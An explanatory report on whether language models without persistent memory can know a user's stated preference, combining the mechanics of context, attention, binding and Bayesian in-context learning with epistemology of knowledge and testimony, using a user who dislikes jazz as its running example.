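# Whether language models without persistent memory can know what their users prefer

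## The question, and what a model without memory keeps

A large language model is a program that calculates how a piece of text is likely to continue. Chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them for advice that depends on who is asking, such as what to cook, where to stay or which car to buy. Users often say what they like before they ask, and the advice often fits. Whether the model knows what they like is harder to say, because the model itself keeps nothing once a conversation ends. Answering this requires some engineering to establish what happens to a user's words, and some philosophy to establish what it would take to know another person's tastes.

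*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), by Zhao, Hong and colleagues, introduced a test called PrefEval. In one example, a user tells an assistant "I don't like jazz" and later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans, where jazz is one of the main attractions. A good personal assistant should leave the jazz out. Many of the models that the researchers tested in 2024 failed at tasks of this kind. But suppose a model succeeds, and recommends a cooking class and a walk through the Garden District but no jazz clubs. Does it know that the user dislikes jazz?

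Zhao and colleagues built their test from pairs of a preference and a later question, where an ordinary answer to the question would probably go against the preference. To find such pairs, they put candidate questions to five models without telling them the preference, and favoured the questions whose answers went against it most often. A travel answer about New Orleans that omits jazz is therefore some evidence that the user's earlier remark made a difference. A single answer is weaker evidence, since a model may omit jazz from a short list by chance.

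### What the model receives at each turn

Shanahan (2022) explains in *Talking About Large Language Models* that models handle text in units called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The model computes these probabilities using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use, such as a conversation about New Orleans, does not change them.

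The context is all the text the model works from when it produces its next token: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or notes the software has inserted. Its maximum size is called the context window. OpenAI counts both input and output towards this limit, and lists a maximum of 128,000 tokens for one of its 2024 models.

In this report, a session is one conversation, from an empty transcript to its end. Zhao and colleagues use the word differently, for a stretch of conversation on a single topic. Their "multi-session" tests place several such stretches in one context, so they test what a model does with a long transcript, not what happens after the user closes the window and comes back the next day.

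Engineers call these models stateless. A developer reaches the model through an interface for programs (an API) and has to decide what to send. Anthropic's guide to building on the Claude models, *Using the Messages API*, states that "you always send the full conversational history", and OpenAI describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". In the jazz case, the application sends the user's remark about jazz along with its standing instructions, and the calculation ends once the model has returned a polite acknowledgement. When she asks about New Orleans, the application sends the remark, the acknowledgement and the new question together, and the model processes all of it to produce an answer. Providers often save intermediate results to avoid repeating the arithmetic, which makes the reply cheaper and faster without adding anything to the text it depends on.

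Silva (2025), in *Understanding LLM Memory*, shows the effect with a small model that runs in a web browser. He asks it for 2 + 2, then asks it to add 2 more to the result, sending only the second message. The model has no result to add to. When he sends the same request again with the earlier question and answer before it, the model completes the sum. The only difference between the two attempts is the text the model receives.

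The transcript therefore need not be genuine, though users seldom see this. Anthropic lets developers write earlier assistant replies themselves and submit them as though Claude had produced them. A developer could also write the user's messages, and attribute "I don't like jazz" to someone who loves it. The model would then leave jazz out of its answer just as if the user had written the remark, because the tokens are the same either way.

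Some services have begun to store conversations so that developers don't have to resend them, which makes the word "stateless" slightly ambiguous. Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps a conversation on its own servers until five minutes after the last request, so the application sends only what is new. OpenAI offers a conversation record that an application can reuse across sessions and devices. In both cases the model must still receive the earlier text, and when an application links a new reply to previous ones, OpenAI bills all the earlier input again.

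"Stateless" therefore describes the model much better than it describes the product a user deals with. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, lists two opposite errors: that the assistant learns from a user's chats and remembers her, and that it is stateless and remembers nothing. On his account, "stateless" means only that the weights stay fixed during use. Information can be in the weights, in the context, or in the product's own storage outside the model, and Lin recommends asking where a given piece of information is before asking whether the model remembers it. In the jazz case, the model's weights hold the fact that New Orleans is famous for jazz, which it learned in training. The woman's dislike of jazz is in the context, if it is anywhere the model can use, and there may also be a copy in the product's storage.

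### Three situations

The user can ask about New Orleans in three situations, which differ in the text that reaches the model along with her question.

She may ask later in the same session, when her remark is further up in the transcript, word for word. This is the most favourable situation for the model, but the remark can still be lost. A conversation can outgrow the context window, and developers may trim it sooner to save money; Silva mentions keeping only the last ten messages or so as a simple method. The oldest text is removed first. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, points out that this happens regardless of importance, so a remark about an allergy has no better chance of staying than one about the weather. Once her remark is gone, the model has no more to go on than if she had never made it, even though she still appears to be in the same session.

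If she opens a new session, the application sends the model only its instructions and her new question. The model has the same weights as before and no access to her remark about jazz, so it will answer as it would answer a stranger, very likely including jazz clubs. If it leaves them out, her dislike isn't the reason. Companies may keep logs of conversations and train later models on them, a possibility Lin includes in his account. That would change a future model's weights, slowly and with uncertain results, but it wouldn't affect the answer to a question she asks tomorrow.

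Or she may open a new session into which software has inserted a saved note. This requires persistent memory, a store that outlasts the session and lets the product add information about her to the context of later ones. Silva reconstructs how ChatGPT's version works. The model has a tool for recording facts about the user, and according to its instructions, whatever it records will appear in the context of future conversations. In a test message, Silva asks it to remember that he prefers Polars to Pandas, two software libraries for handling tables of data. The application can save the note as a plain text file and add it to the context next time. In the jazz case, the note might read "User dislikes jazz", and the model would process it like any other text.

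If the software does not fetch a stored note, the user is in the empty-context situation. Natangelo imagines a user who mentions a food allergy in her first session and asks for help with meal planning in her fifth. He argues that current systems fail here, because the allergy may be on file and still not come back into the context unless she mentions it again. His paper is conceptual and offers the case as an illustration, without a measured failure rate, so it does not establish that products in general behave this way.

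People do confuse these situations. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real exchanges and found users who referred to previous conversations as if the model had access to them. One asked to be reminded of an earlier instruction, and the model replied that each interaction was stateless and that the user would have to provide the information again. Another kept insisting that the script under discussion had already been supplied. The researchers left out users who pasted in the old conversation themselves, reasonably assuming that these people did not expect the model to remember it.

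A user who reads "I know you prefer..." has reason to stop repeating herself. If the preference is really an allergy, she may be harmed when her words are no longer in the context. She also cannot tell from the phrase alone whether it is based on something she said a minute ago, a saved note that she might want to correct, or a guess.

### Fit, belief and knowledge

"Does the model know that she dislikes jazz?" can mean at least three things, and people often disagree about such cases because they are answering different versions of the question.

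Some people who ask whether a model knows a user's preference mean only whether its output fits that preference. Anyone can check this by comparing the reply with what the user said. In PrefEval, another language model makes the comparison, and its instructions count a reply that never mentions the preference as respecting it, so long as no recommendation goes against it. A separate check looks for phrases such as "Since you mentioned you dislike...". Zhao and colleagues need that check because a reply can state the preference correctly and then recommend something that contradicts it, which they treat as its own category of error. An assistant could write that it knows a user doesn't care for jazz and then send her to a jazz club. The grading also takes the stated preference as its standard. If she said she didn't care for jazz while in a bad mood after one dull concert, an itinerary without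 jazz would fit her words but perhaps not her tastes.

An answer that fits her preferences does not by itself show that the model has a belief about her. A filter that deleted every line containing the word "jazz" from every travel answer would give her a suitable list, but nobody would say that the filter had a view about what she likes. Shanahan compares two short conversations. Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, then asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering program built on a language model. Both answer Burundi, and Alice might fairly say that both of them knew. Shanahan doubts that "knew" means the same thing in the two cases. Bob has spent years with Alice, knows her interests and what she already understands, and shapes his answer accordingly. Shanahan argues that BOT does not know that a person is asking, and so knows nothing about that person.

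If Shanahan is right, the jazz question has a short answer, at least for a program as simple as BOT. But the hidden text that makes BOT behave like a conversational partner begins by stating that this is a conversation between a user, "a human", and an AI agent. The information that a person is asking is therefore in the context, just as the remark about jazz is, so his denial must rest on what a system has to be able to do with information before it counts as believing anything. Shanahan does think that belief requires more, including some means of checking claims against the world, though he says a system based on a language model might in principle qualify. He was writing in 2022 and early 2023, about a bare question-answerer with no tools and no saved notes. The philosopher David Chalmers is more permissive. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he attributes "quasi-beliefs"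 to these systems, meaning states that one can infer from behaviour while leaving open whether they are beliefs in the full sense.

Even a real belief might not be knowledge. Philosophers generally hold that a person can know only what is true, and that being right by luck is not enough. Suppose the user shares her account with a flatmate who once complained about jazz. The software saved a note of the complaint, and now inserts it when the user asks about New Orleans. She can't stand jazz either, so the reply fits her tastes. If the model has a belief about her, that belief is true, but only because two people who share an account happen to dislike the same music.

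## How a stated preference changes the output

Whether the model believes anything about the user depends partly on what her remark does to the calculation behind its answer. That calculation produces a probability for each token that could come next, which one can write as

P(next token | context; W)

where W stands for the weights and the vertical bar means "given". Conditioning is the dependence of these probabilities on the text in the context while W stays the same. To get the probability of a whole reply, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the context plus the tokens already produced.

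Suppose an application sends the model the question "What should I do on an evening in New Orleans?" and then, in a separate request, the same question with "I don't like jazz" in front of it. In both cases, the reply so far is "You could spend the evening at a". To use invented numbers, the remark might lower the probability that the next word is "jazz" from 0.40 to 0.04 and raise the probability of "cooking" from 0.15 to 0.24. The software usually picks the next word at random in proportion to these probabilities, so even without the remark, about 60 replies in 100 would avoid jazz at this point.

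The formula doesn't guarantee that the probabilities move in the right direction. The remark also puts the word "jazz" into the context, and a badly trained model might recommend jazz more often as a result. The models that failed PrefEval in 2024 also had the user's preference in their context.

### Attention

Language models of this kind use a design called the transformer, which *Where is the Mind?* describes (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and a feedforward layer, which works on each position separately. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

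An attention layer uses the weights to calculate three further vectors for each token. The key works like an index entry for the kind of information at that position, and the value carries the information itself. The query represents what the current position needs from the text before it. The layer multiplies the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. In the notation of *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026), this is

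Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key vector. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax function makes the shares: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.

In a simplified example, only three earlier positions affect the prediction of the word after "spend the evening at a". The score is 2 for "jazz" in the user's remark, and 0 each for "evening" and "Orleans" in her question. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the exponentials sum to about 9.39, and the shares are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The layer's output is about 0.79 times the value at "jazz" plus 0.11 times each of the other two values. If the application deletes the remark, the output is instead 0.5 times the value at "evening" plus 0.5 times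 the value at "Orleans".

A large share of attention on "jazz" steers the reply away from jazz clubs only if the value at that position also carries the dislike. The value can do this because "jazz" comes after "I don't like", and earlier attention layers can copy information from those words into the vector for "jazz". Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this kind of process with the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". An attention layer carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where feedforward layers combine the two names and add associated facts from the weights, including that he plays basketball. Attention then carries this information to the last position, and the model predicts "basketball".

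Attention doesn't use later tokens, so the question that follows her remark can't affect the keys and values the model calculates for it. The software can therefore store these intermediate results in the KV cache and reuse them for every later token, which providers do to make replies cheaper. In Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin use these links to argue that a conversation with one model has a single mind.

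The cache is much more detailed than the transcript, but it is not an additional record of the user. If a server discards it, the same model can rebuild it from the transcript with only small rounding differences. A different model cannot use the old cache and has to calculate its own from the same text.

### Information in the weights and in the context

In the Michael Jordan example, the name comes from the context and "basketball" comes from the weights. An answer about New Orleans similarly combines the user's remark with what the model learned about the city in training.

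Researchers can partly tell from a model's internal activations whether it took an answer from its weights or from the context. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built pairs of tasks from Wikipedia passages. They checked whether a model could name a person or place without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed every mention of the name, so that the model had to supply it from its weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so that the model had to read it from the context. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations then identified the source with a macro-F1 score of up to 0.96 out of 1. Classifiers that saw only the wording of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain some of the result but far from all of it.

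Brink and colleagues also found that using the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70%. In the jazz case, a model would make the equivalent mistake if it relied on the general popularity of jazz clubs despite having the user's remark in its context. They tested three small models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, on tasks about encyclopaedic names, so the figures may not carry over to personal preferences.

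### Keeping two people's tastes apart

Suppose a user planning a trip for her sister writes "My sister dislikes jazz, her brother loves it". A model that only registered the words "dislikes", "loves" and "jazz" couldn't tell whose taste to follow. The model has to tie each attitude to the right person, which researchers call binding.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model then had to name the city where Bob lives. They proposed that the model adds a vector, which serves as a label, to its internal representation of each person and each country. Alice and France share one label, Bob and Thailand share another, and the model answers by finding the country whose label matches the person's.

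To test this, they estimated the difference between the two labels and used it to swap them inside LLaMA 30B without changing the text. When they swapped the labels on only the countries or only the people, the model now put Alice in Bangkok, and the share of answers that fitted the original text fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Swapping both sets of labels restored the original pairing, and accuracy rose to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. This is strong evidence because changing the labels changed the answers as the researchers had predicted. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, though one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

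Those texts involved only two or three people. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20, with sentences closer to stated preferences: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea." A model asked what Tim loves should answer "tea". The researchers also ran the model on a second text, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the internal state at the last token of this run into the first run, just before the model retrieved its answer. If the copied state meant "whatever the second person loves", the model would now answer "jam". If it meant "whatever Ann loves", the model would answer "ale", and if it pointed directly to the word "pie", the model would answer "pie".

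The models used all three mechanisms, in proportions that depended on an entry's place in the list. Position mattered most at the beginning and end. In the middle of a 20-person list, it explained only about 20% of one small model's behaviour and often pointed to a neighbouring entry. The other two mechanisms were more precise and made up for much of this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. Their simple formula combining all three mechanisms matched one model's probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every entry as equally likely.

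Keeping track of a user and one brother is much easier than keeping track of a list of 20, although ordinary conversation includes pronouns and indirect hints that these templates leave out. A model that confuses the user with the brother may have all the necessary words in its context and still link them wrongly. Models can also lose track of preferences in very long conversations, which is a question for behavioural tests.

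### The Bayesian account

Attention and binding describe how information travels, but they don't explain why a sentence shifts the probabilities by a particular amount. One influential answer treats the model as if it were estimating a hidden quantity. This idea began as an explanation of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its context while its weights stay fixed. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits it to Xie, Liang and colleagues' *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021).

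They start from the fact that documents tend to keep to a theme. A short biography gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model that has worked out which kind of document it is reading can predict the next word better. If a prompt runs "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", the same ability leads the model to "Polish". Xie and colleagues call the hidden theme a concept, and write the prediction as an average over all possible concepts:

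P(output | prompt) = ∫ P(output | concept, prompt) P(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The average weights each concept by its probability given the prompt. As the number of examples grows, the right concept provably comes to dominate the average if it differs enough from the others.

In the jazz case, the hidden fact could be whether the user dislikes jazz. Suppose the probability that she does is 0.2 before she has said anything. Suppose also that someone who dislikes jazz would make the remark with a probability of 0.9, and someone who doesn't would make it with a probability of 0.01, perhaps as a joke or on behalf of a friend. These numbers are invented too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

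P(dislikes jazz | remark) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.188 ≈ 0.96

Few people announce their taste in music 90% of the time, but the answer depends only on the ratio of 0.9 to 0.01, so using 0.09 and 0.001 would give the same result.

The output probability is then a sum of two terms. Suppose the next word is "jazz" with probability 0.02 for someone who dislikes jazz and 0.5 for anyone else. Before the remark, the overall probability is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.40. After the remark, it is 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.5, or about 0.04. These are the probabilities from the two New Orleans prompts. A model could produce them without storing the figure 0.96 anywhere, because the account describes only the model's predictions, not how it computes them.

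The proof doesn't fully cover this case. It assumes that the model reproduces the statistics of its training text perfectly, that the text comes from a simple kind of random process (a hidden Markov model), and that the prompt consists of repeated examples. A single sentence about the user's taste isn't a series of examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from such toy settings to large models, but whether those models update as Bayes' rule requires still needs to be tested.

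Studies have found mixed results on whether language models update probabilities as a Bayesian would. The order in which independent pieces of evidence arrive should make no difference to a Bayesian. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, cite earlier studies in which it did make a difference to models, including one from 2026 which concluded that models are Bayesian only on average over different orders. In their own test, they invented worlds with eight classes of protein and asked models to update the probability of each class, given the starting probabilities, the results of experiments, and the rules linking each class to those results. Models that answered immediately strayed far from the correct values after only a few experiments, but recent models that could write out their reasoning first were close to exact in the simpler version of the task.

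This supports the claim that models can apply Bayes' rule more than it supports the idea of implicit inference. A model that writes out the calculation adds each step to its context and works from it, whereas Xie and colleagues meant inference that happens without written steps. A travel assistant that answers straight away may therefore adjust its suggestions in the right direction after a remark about jazz, but by the wrong amount.

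Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related future events, to see whether the answers were consistent with each other. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers were inconsistent more than 50% of the time in almost every test. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B was inconsistent in only one of 30 scenarios. Filbry and colleagues attribute the difference to models having no lasting representation that is shared across conversations. If that is right, even a model's general estimates, such as how many visitors to New Orleans like jazz, may change from one session to the next.

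Inferring a preference from choices is harder than reading a stated one. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, using a simulated traveller who never states their fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the traveller wanted. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, agreed with the ideal Bayesian recommendation barely more often than the one time in three expected by chance. Agreement rose to 84% after further training on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, but only to 69% after training on the traveller's actual choices. The extra training changed the model's weights, which made it better at learning from choices, but information about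 a particular traveller still came from the context.

### Implicit changes to the weights

Other researchers compare the effect of context to training. Training usually works by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the model's errors. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that simplified transformers, trained on toy problems, process the examples in a prompt in a way that amounts to such steps. The paper's own, more general result is that, for a transformer block, adding text to the context has exactly the same effect on the output as leaving the text out and changing some of the weights.

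The idea is easiest to see with single numbers. Suppose an attention layer passes on the number 2 without the remark about jazz and 4 with it, and the next layer multiplies by a weight of 3. With the remark, the result is 12. One would also get 12 by deleting the remark and raising the weight to 6. For real layers, which use vectors and a matrix of weights W, the smallest change that does this is

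ΔW = (W δA) Aᵀ / ‖A‖²

where A is the attention layer's output without the remark and δA is the difference the remark makes. With the numbers above, this gives 3 × 2 × 2 / 4, or 3, which is the required increase. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in the text, to later blocks, and to more realistic versions of the block. They checked it on simple regression problems, not on conversations.

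Dherin and colleagues state that no computer performs this change. The model's weights stay the same, and the equivalent change is different for each token the model processes. The link to gradient descent is weaker than it sounds because, as they point out, any series of additions to the weights can be rewritten in the form of gradient descent. They show an exact match with one real step of gradient descent only for a simplified kind of attention with specially chosen weights.

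The result weakens one argument that a model cannot have learned the user's preference because its weights never changed, since a model whose weights had changed in the right way would give the same output. But the equivalent change lasts only as long as her remark is in the context, so the model will not remember her in the next session. The result is also compatible with the Bayesian account, which concerns how far the probabilities should move. For a stated preference, the experiments on binding are the most direct evidence about the mechanism, because the researchers altered the model's internal state and saw the answer change.

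According to all these accounts, the remark causally affects the output. Anyone can check this for a given model by deleting only that sentence and comparing the probabilities. Passing this check doesn't establish whether the model believes or knows anything about the user. A simple filter that removed jazz clubs from travel answers whenever it found the words "I don't like jazz" would also pass. Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text when it answers in accordance with that text, but they add in a footnote that they don't claim it has beliefs as humans do.

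## What knowing a person's preference requires

Suppose the user's remark does steer the model away from jazz clubs. Whether the model then knows something about her depends partly on what "she dislikes jazz" means, because it can describe several different facts.

### What a preference is

Her remark, "I don't like jazz", is a stated preference. It may reflect a settled preference, a lasting tendency to avoid jazz and to enjoy it less than other music. A choice can also show a preference. If a jazz club and a cooking class cost the same and she picks the class, she preferred the class, at least for that evening. What people say, what they choose and what they generally like don't always agree. Someone who can't stand jazz may spend an evening in a jazz club because her friends are there, and people may say they dislike jazz when they love it.

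Knowing that a user said she dislikes jazz is much easier than knowing that she dislikes it. Anyone who reads the transcript correctly can know what she said, provided she wrote the message herself. Inferring her taste from her words is a further step, which fails if she was joking or being polite.

She may also have no settled preference to report. In *The construction of preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) argues that people often construct their preferences when someone asks about them. He and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in a Las Vegas casino with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at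 which they would sell each bet, people priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

It is hard to say which bet these people preferred, because their answers changed with how the researchers asked. Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires, the last of whom says of his decisions, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Two economists tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it. Later experiments eliminated the reversals, but only in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

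Most people are more familiar with music than with casino bets. A woman who has been walking out of jazz concerts for twenty years already dislikes jazz when a travel assistant asks about it. But if the assistant asks whether she would rather take a cooking class or a river cruise, and she has never thought about either, she may well be making up her mind as she types. If so, the question helps to produce the preference it asks about, and a differently worded question might have produced another one. According to the review *Values and preferences*, the dispute over whether preferences are constructed depends on what "constructed" means, and if it only means that preferences change with context, all of them are constructed.

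### Justified true belief

Whether a model has beliefs is a separate question. To set it aside for now, imagine that a human travel adviser answers the user's messages. He has never met her and sees only the transcript, but he certainly has beliefs.

On the traditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out, the adviser knows that the user dislikes jazz if and only if

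1. she does dislike jazz,
2. he believes that she does, and
3. his belief is justified.

Knowing something requires believing it outright, which is more than thinking it fairly likely. The belief must also be justified, which excludes lucky guesses. If someone becomes convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he was right but he didn't know. Philosophers disagree about what justification is. Some think it depends only on what is in the believer's mind, such as his evidence, while others think it can depend on outside facts, such as how often his way of forming beliefs leads to true ones.

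People also use "know" more loosely. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone organising a surprise party wants to know whether Eugene, the guest of honour, knows about it. She probably only wants to find out whether he believes there will be a party, and doesn't care how he came to believe it. A user who says that an app "knows" she hates jazz may be using the word in the same way. Most philosophers who accept this loose sense think there is also a stricter one, which their theories are about.

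In 1963, Edmund Gettier published two cases of justified true belief that did not seem to be knowledge. Linda Zagzebski later described how to construct more of them by starting with a belief that is justified but false, then changing the story so that it becomes true by luck. This method also works for beliefs about preferences. Suppose the user likes jazz, but tells the adviser she doesn't because the friend she is travelling with hates it and is reading over her shoulder. He reasonably believes her, but he is wrong. That evening she goes to a four-hour concert that puts her off jazz for good. The next morning his belief is true, and he has the same justification as before. Yet he doesn't seem to know that she dislikes jazz, since his only evidence is something untrue she said out of politeness.

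### Reliability, sensitivity and safety

One response to Gettier, reliabilism, drops justification and requires instead that a reliable process produced the belief, meaning one that mostly leads to true beliefs. Reliabilism appealed to Fred Dretske because it allows a frog or a dog to know things without having reasons for them, which also makes it an attractive place to start with machines. But believing what people say about their own taste in music is a fairly reliable process, and the adviser did that before the concert. Simple reliabilism therefore also counts him as knowing the next morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives other examples of the same problem.

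Robert Nozick proposed a different test, called sensitivity:

If p were false, S would not believe that p.

Here p is the claim and S is the person who may know it. If the user had still liked jazz after the concert, the adviser would have believed that she disliked it anyway, so his belief isn't sensitive and he doesn't know. If she had sincerely told him that she disliked jazz, his belief would normally be sensitive, because she wouldn't have said that if she liked jazz.

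Most philosophers nevertheless reject sensitivity as a requirement, because it leads to odd combinations of verdicts. Suppose the adviser believes that the sincere user isn't a jazz lover putting on a flawless act. If she were, he would still believe that she wasn't, so this belief fails the test. He would then know that she dislikes jazz without knowing that she isn't a jazz lover pretending to dislike it, which sounds absurd.

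Safety avoids this result. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard each defend a version of it, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares them. Roughly:

In all nearby possible situations where S believes that p in the same way, p is true.

In other words, S could not easily have been wrong. If there was no real risk that the sincere user was pretending, the adviser can know that she isn't. After the concert, however, his belief is unsafe, because she could easily have stayed in that evening and gone on liking jazz. Pritchard's version allows a few errors in situations that are less close to the actual one, whereas Williamson's allows none in any close situation. Neither version includes an exact measure of closeness.

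Safety can also fail when nothing has gone wrong between the speaker and the listener. In a well-known example from Alvin Goldman, a man drives through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. Suppose the adviser's employer similarly tests the staff with invented customers, and this user is the only real one of today's twenty. She dislikes jazz, says so and means it, and if she liked jazz she would have written something else. But he could easily have formed the same sort of belief about a customer who didn't exist. Many philosophers would deny that he knows she dislikes jazz. Sosa, who later defined knowledge as a belief that is true because of the believer's skill, accepts that the man looking at the barn knows it is a barn. Language models are often in a similar position, since developers test them with large numbers of invented user messages, which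 express preferences nobody holds.

### Williamson and Craig on what knowledge is

Philosophers have spent decades adding conditions to true belief without agreeing on a definition of knowledge. Some doubt that knowledge even requires belief. Colin Radford imagined a quiz contestant who thinks he is guessing but gets most of the answers right, because he learned them long ago and never forgot them. Radford concluded that the man knows, for example, when Queen Elizabeth died, without believing it. Experiments suggest that many ordinary speakers react to such cases the same way. Others reply that he does believe it but doesn't trust his belief.

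Williamson thinks it was a mistake to try to define knowledge. He considers it one of the most basic states of mind, not a combination of belief and something else. He still accepts that whatever a person knows is true and that knowledge has to be safe, but he says we often have to decide whether someone knows something before we can decide whether their belief was safe. This makes safety less useful as a test. If he is right, no one can settle whether a model knows a user's preference by first finding a belief in it and then checking further conditions. He also holds that a person's evidence is exactly what that person knows. When the user politely lies about jazz, the adviser's evidence includes that she said she dislikes it, but not that she dislikes it.

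Edward Craig started from what the concept of knowledge is for. People need to know whose word to rely on, and he suggested that calling someone a knower marks that person as a good informant. Suppose the user's sister wants to buy the user concert tickets. If the user has sincerely told the adviser what she likes, the sister would do well to ask him. After the polite lie and the long concert, he would still give the sister the right answer, but only by coincidence. Craig's account faces some counterexamples, but it explains why people care about knowledge. It also suits the practical question of whether anyone should rely on a language model to report what a user likes.

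### Taking someone's word

The adviser's only source is what the user tells him, which philosophers call testimony. Most of them agree that people can gain knowledge from testimony, and Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, says the debate is about how and when they do. Philosophers disagree mainly about what the hearer has to contribute.

Reductionists, following David Hume, require the hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that hearers may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it (a defeater). Mixed views require the hearer to have some reasons, though weaker ones, and the speaker to be reliable in fact. A speaker's reliability also depends on the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems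 of Testimony*, your friends are probably very reliable about what music they like, but some of them are probably much less reliable about politics.

An experienced travel adviser can satisfy the reductionists because he has seen customers come back happy from trips he planned around what they told him. A language model would find this harder, because most of what it learned in training came from things people wrote, which is also testimony. On the non-reductionist view, a model could start by accepting what the user says, as long as nothing in the context gives it a reason for doubt.

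But the hearer must be able to respond to such reasons. Jennifer Lackey describes a man called Quinn who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin truthfully tells Quinn that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn believes him, but would have done so even with massive evidence that Kevin was joking. Lackey argues that Quinn therefore doesn't know that Kevin is moving, although Kevin does. An adviser who accepted "I don't like jazz" straight after a message listing the user's ten favourite jazz records would be like Quinn. So would a model that repeated whatever the user had last said about herself, however strongly the rest of the conversation counted against it.

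What the speaker must contribute is less clear. On one view, testimony can only pass on knowledge that the speaker has. Suppose a user who hasn't heard any jazz since she was six says she dislikes it, but only because she has always said so. She may be right without knowing that she dislikes jazz, in which case, on this view, the adviser can't learn it from her. Against this view, Lackey offers the case of a creationist teacher who correctly teaches evolution without believing it. Her pupils seem to learn something that she doesn't know, because what she tells them comes from good textbooks. The user's remark about jazz has no such reliable source, so if she is a poor judge of her own taste, the adviser has nothing better to rely on.

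### Four variants of the jazz case

Four versions of the story make the conditions easier to compare. In each, the adviser believes the user dislikes jazz, and leaves it out of her trip to New Orleans.

In the simplest case, a woman tells a man that she doesn't like jazz, and it's true. He has good reason to believe her, since people are reliable about their own tastes, and she wouldn't have said this if she liked jazz. Whether he could easily have been wrong depends on how stable her taste is. If she changes her mind about music every week, his belief may be unsafe a few days later, even if it is still true, because it could easily have become false. If her dislike is an ordinary, stable one, he knows that she doesn't like jazz.

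Alternatively, she never mentions music but says that she is 22, and the adviser assumes that someone of her age won't like jazz, which happens to be true of her. Her age gives him at best a weak reason, and the same assumption would mislead him about many other customers. His belief also fails the sensitivity test, since if she loved jazz, she would still be 22 and he would still assume that she disliked it. But if her dislike runs so deep that she could hardly have liked jazz, he is right in every nearby situation where he believes that she dislikes it. The safety test then shows that he doesn't know her preference only if mistakes about other people count as well. Williamson's wording allows this, because he writes that someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case", and another customer of 22 is a similar case.

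The case of the polite untruth is the same as the Gettier story, except that there is no concert. She likes jazz but, for her friend's sake, says she doesn't. The adviser knows what she said, and he has the same justification and uses the same generally reliable method as in the case of the plain statement, but his belief about what she likes is false.

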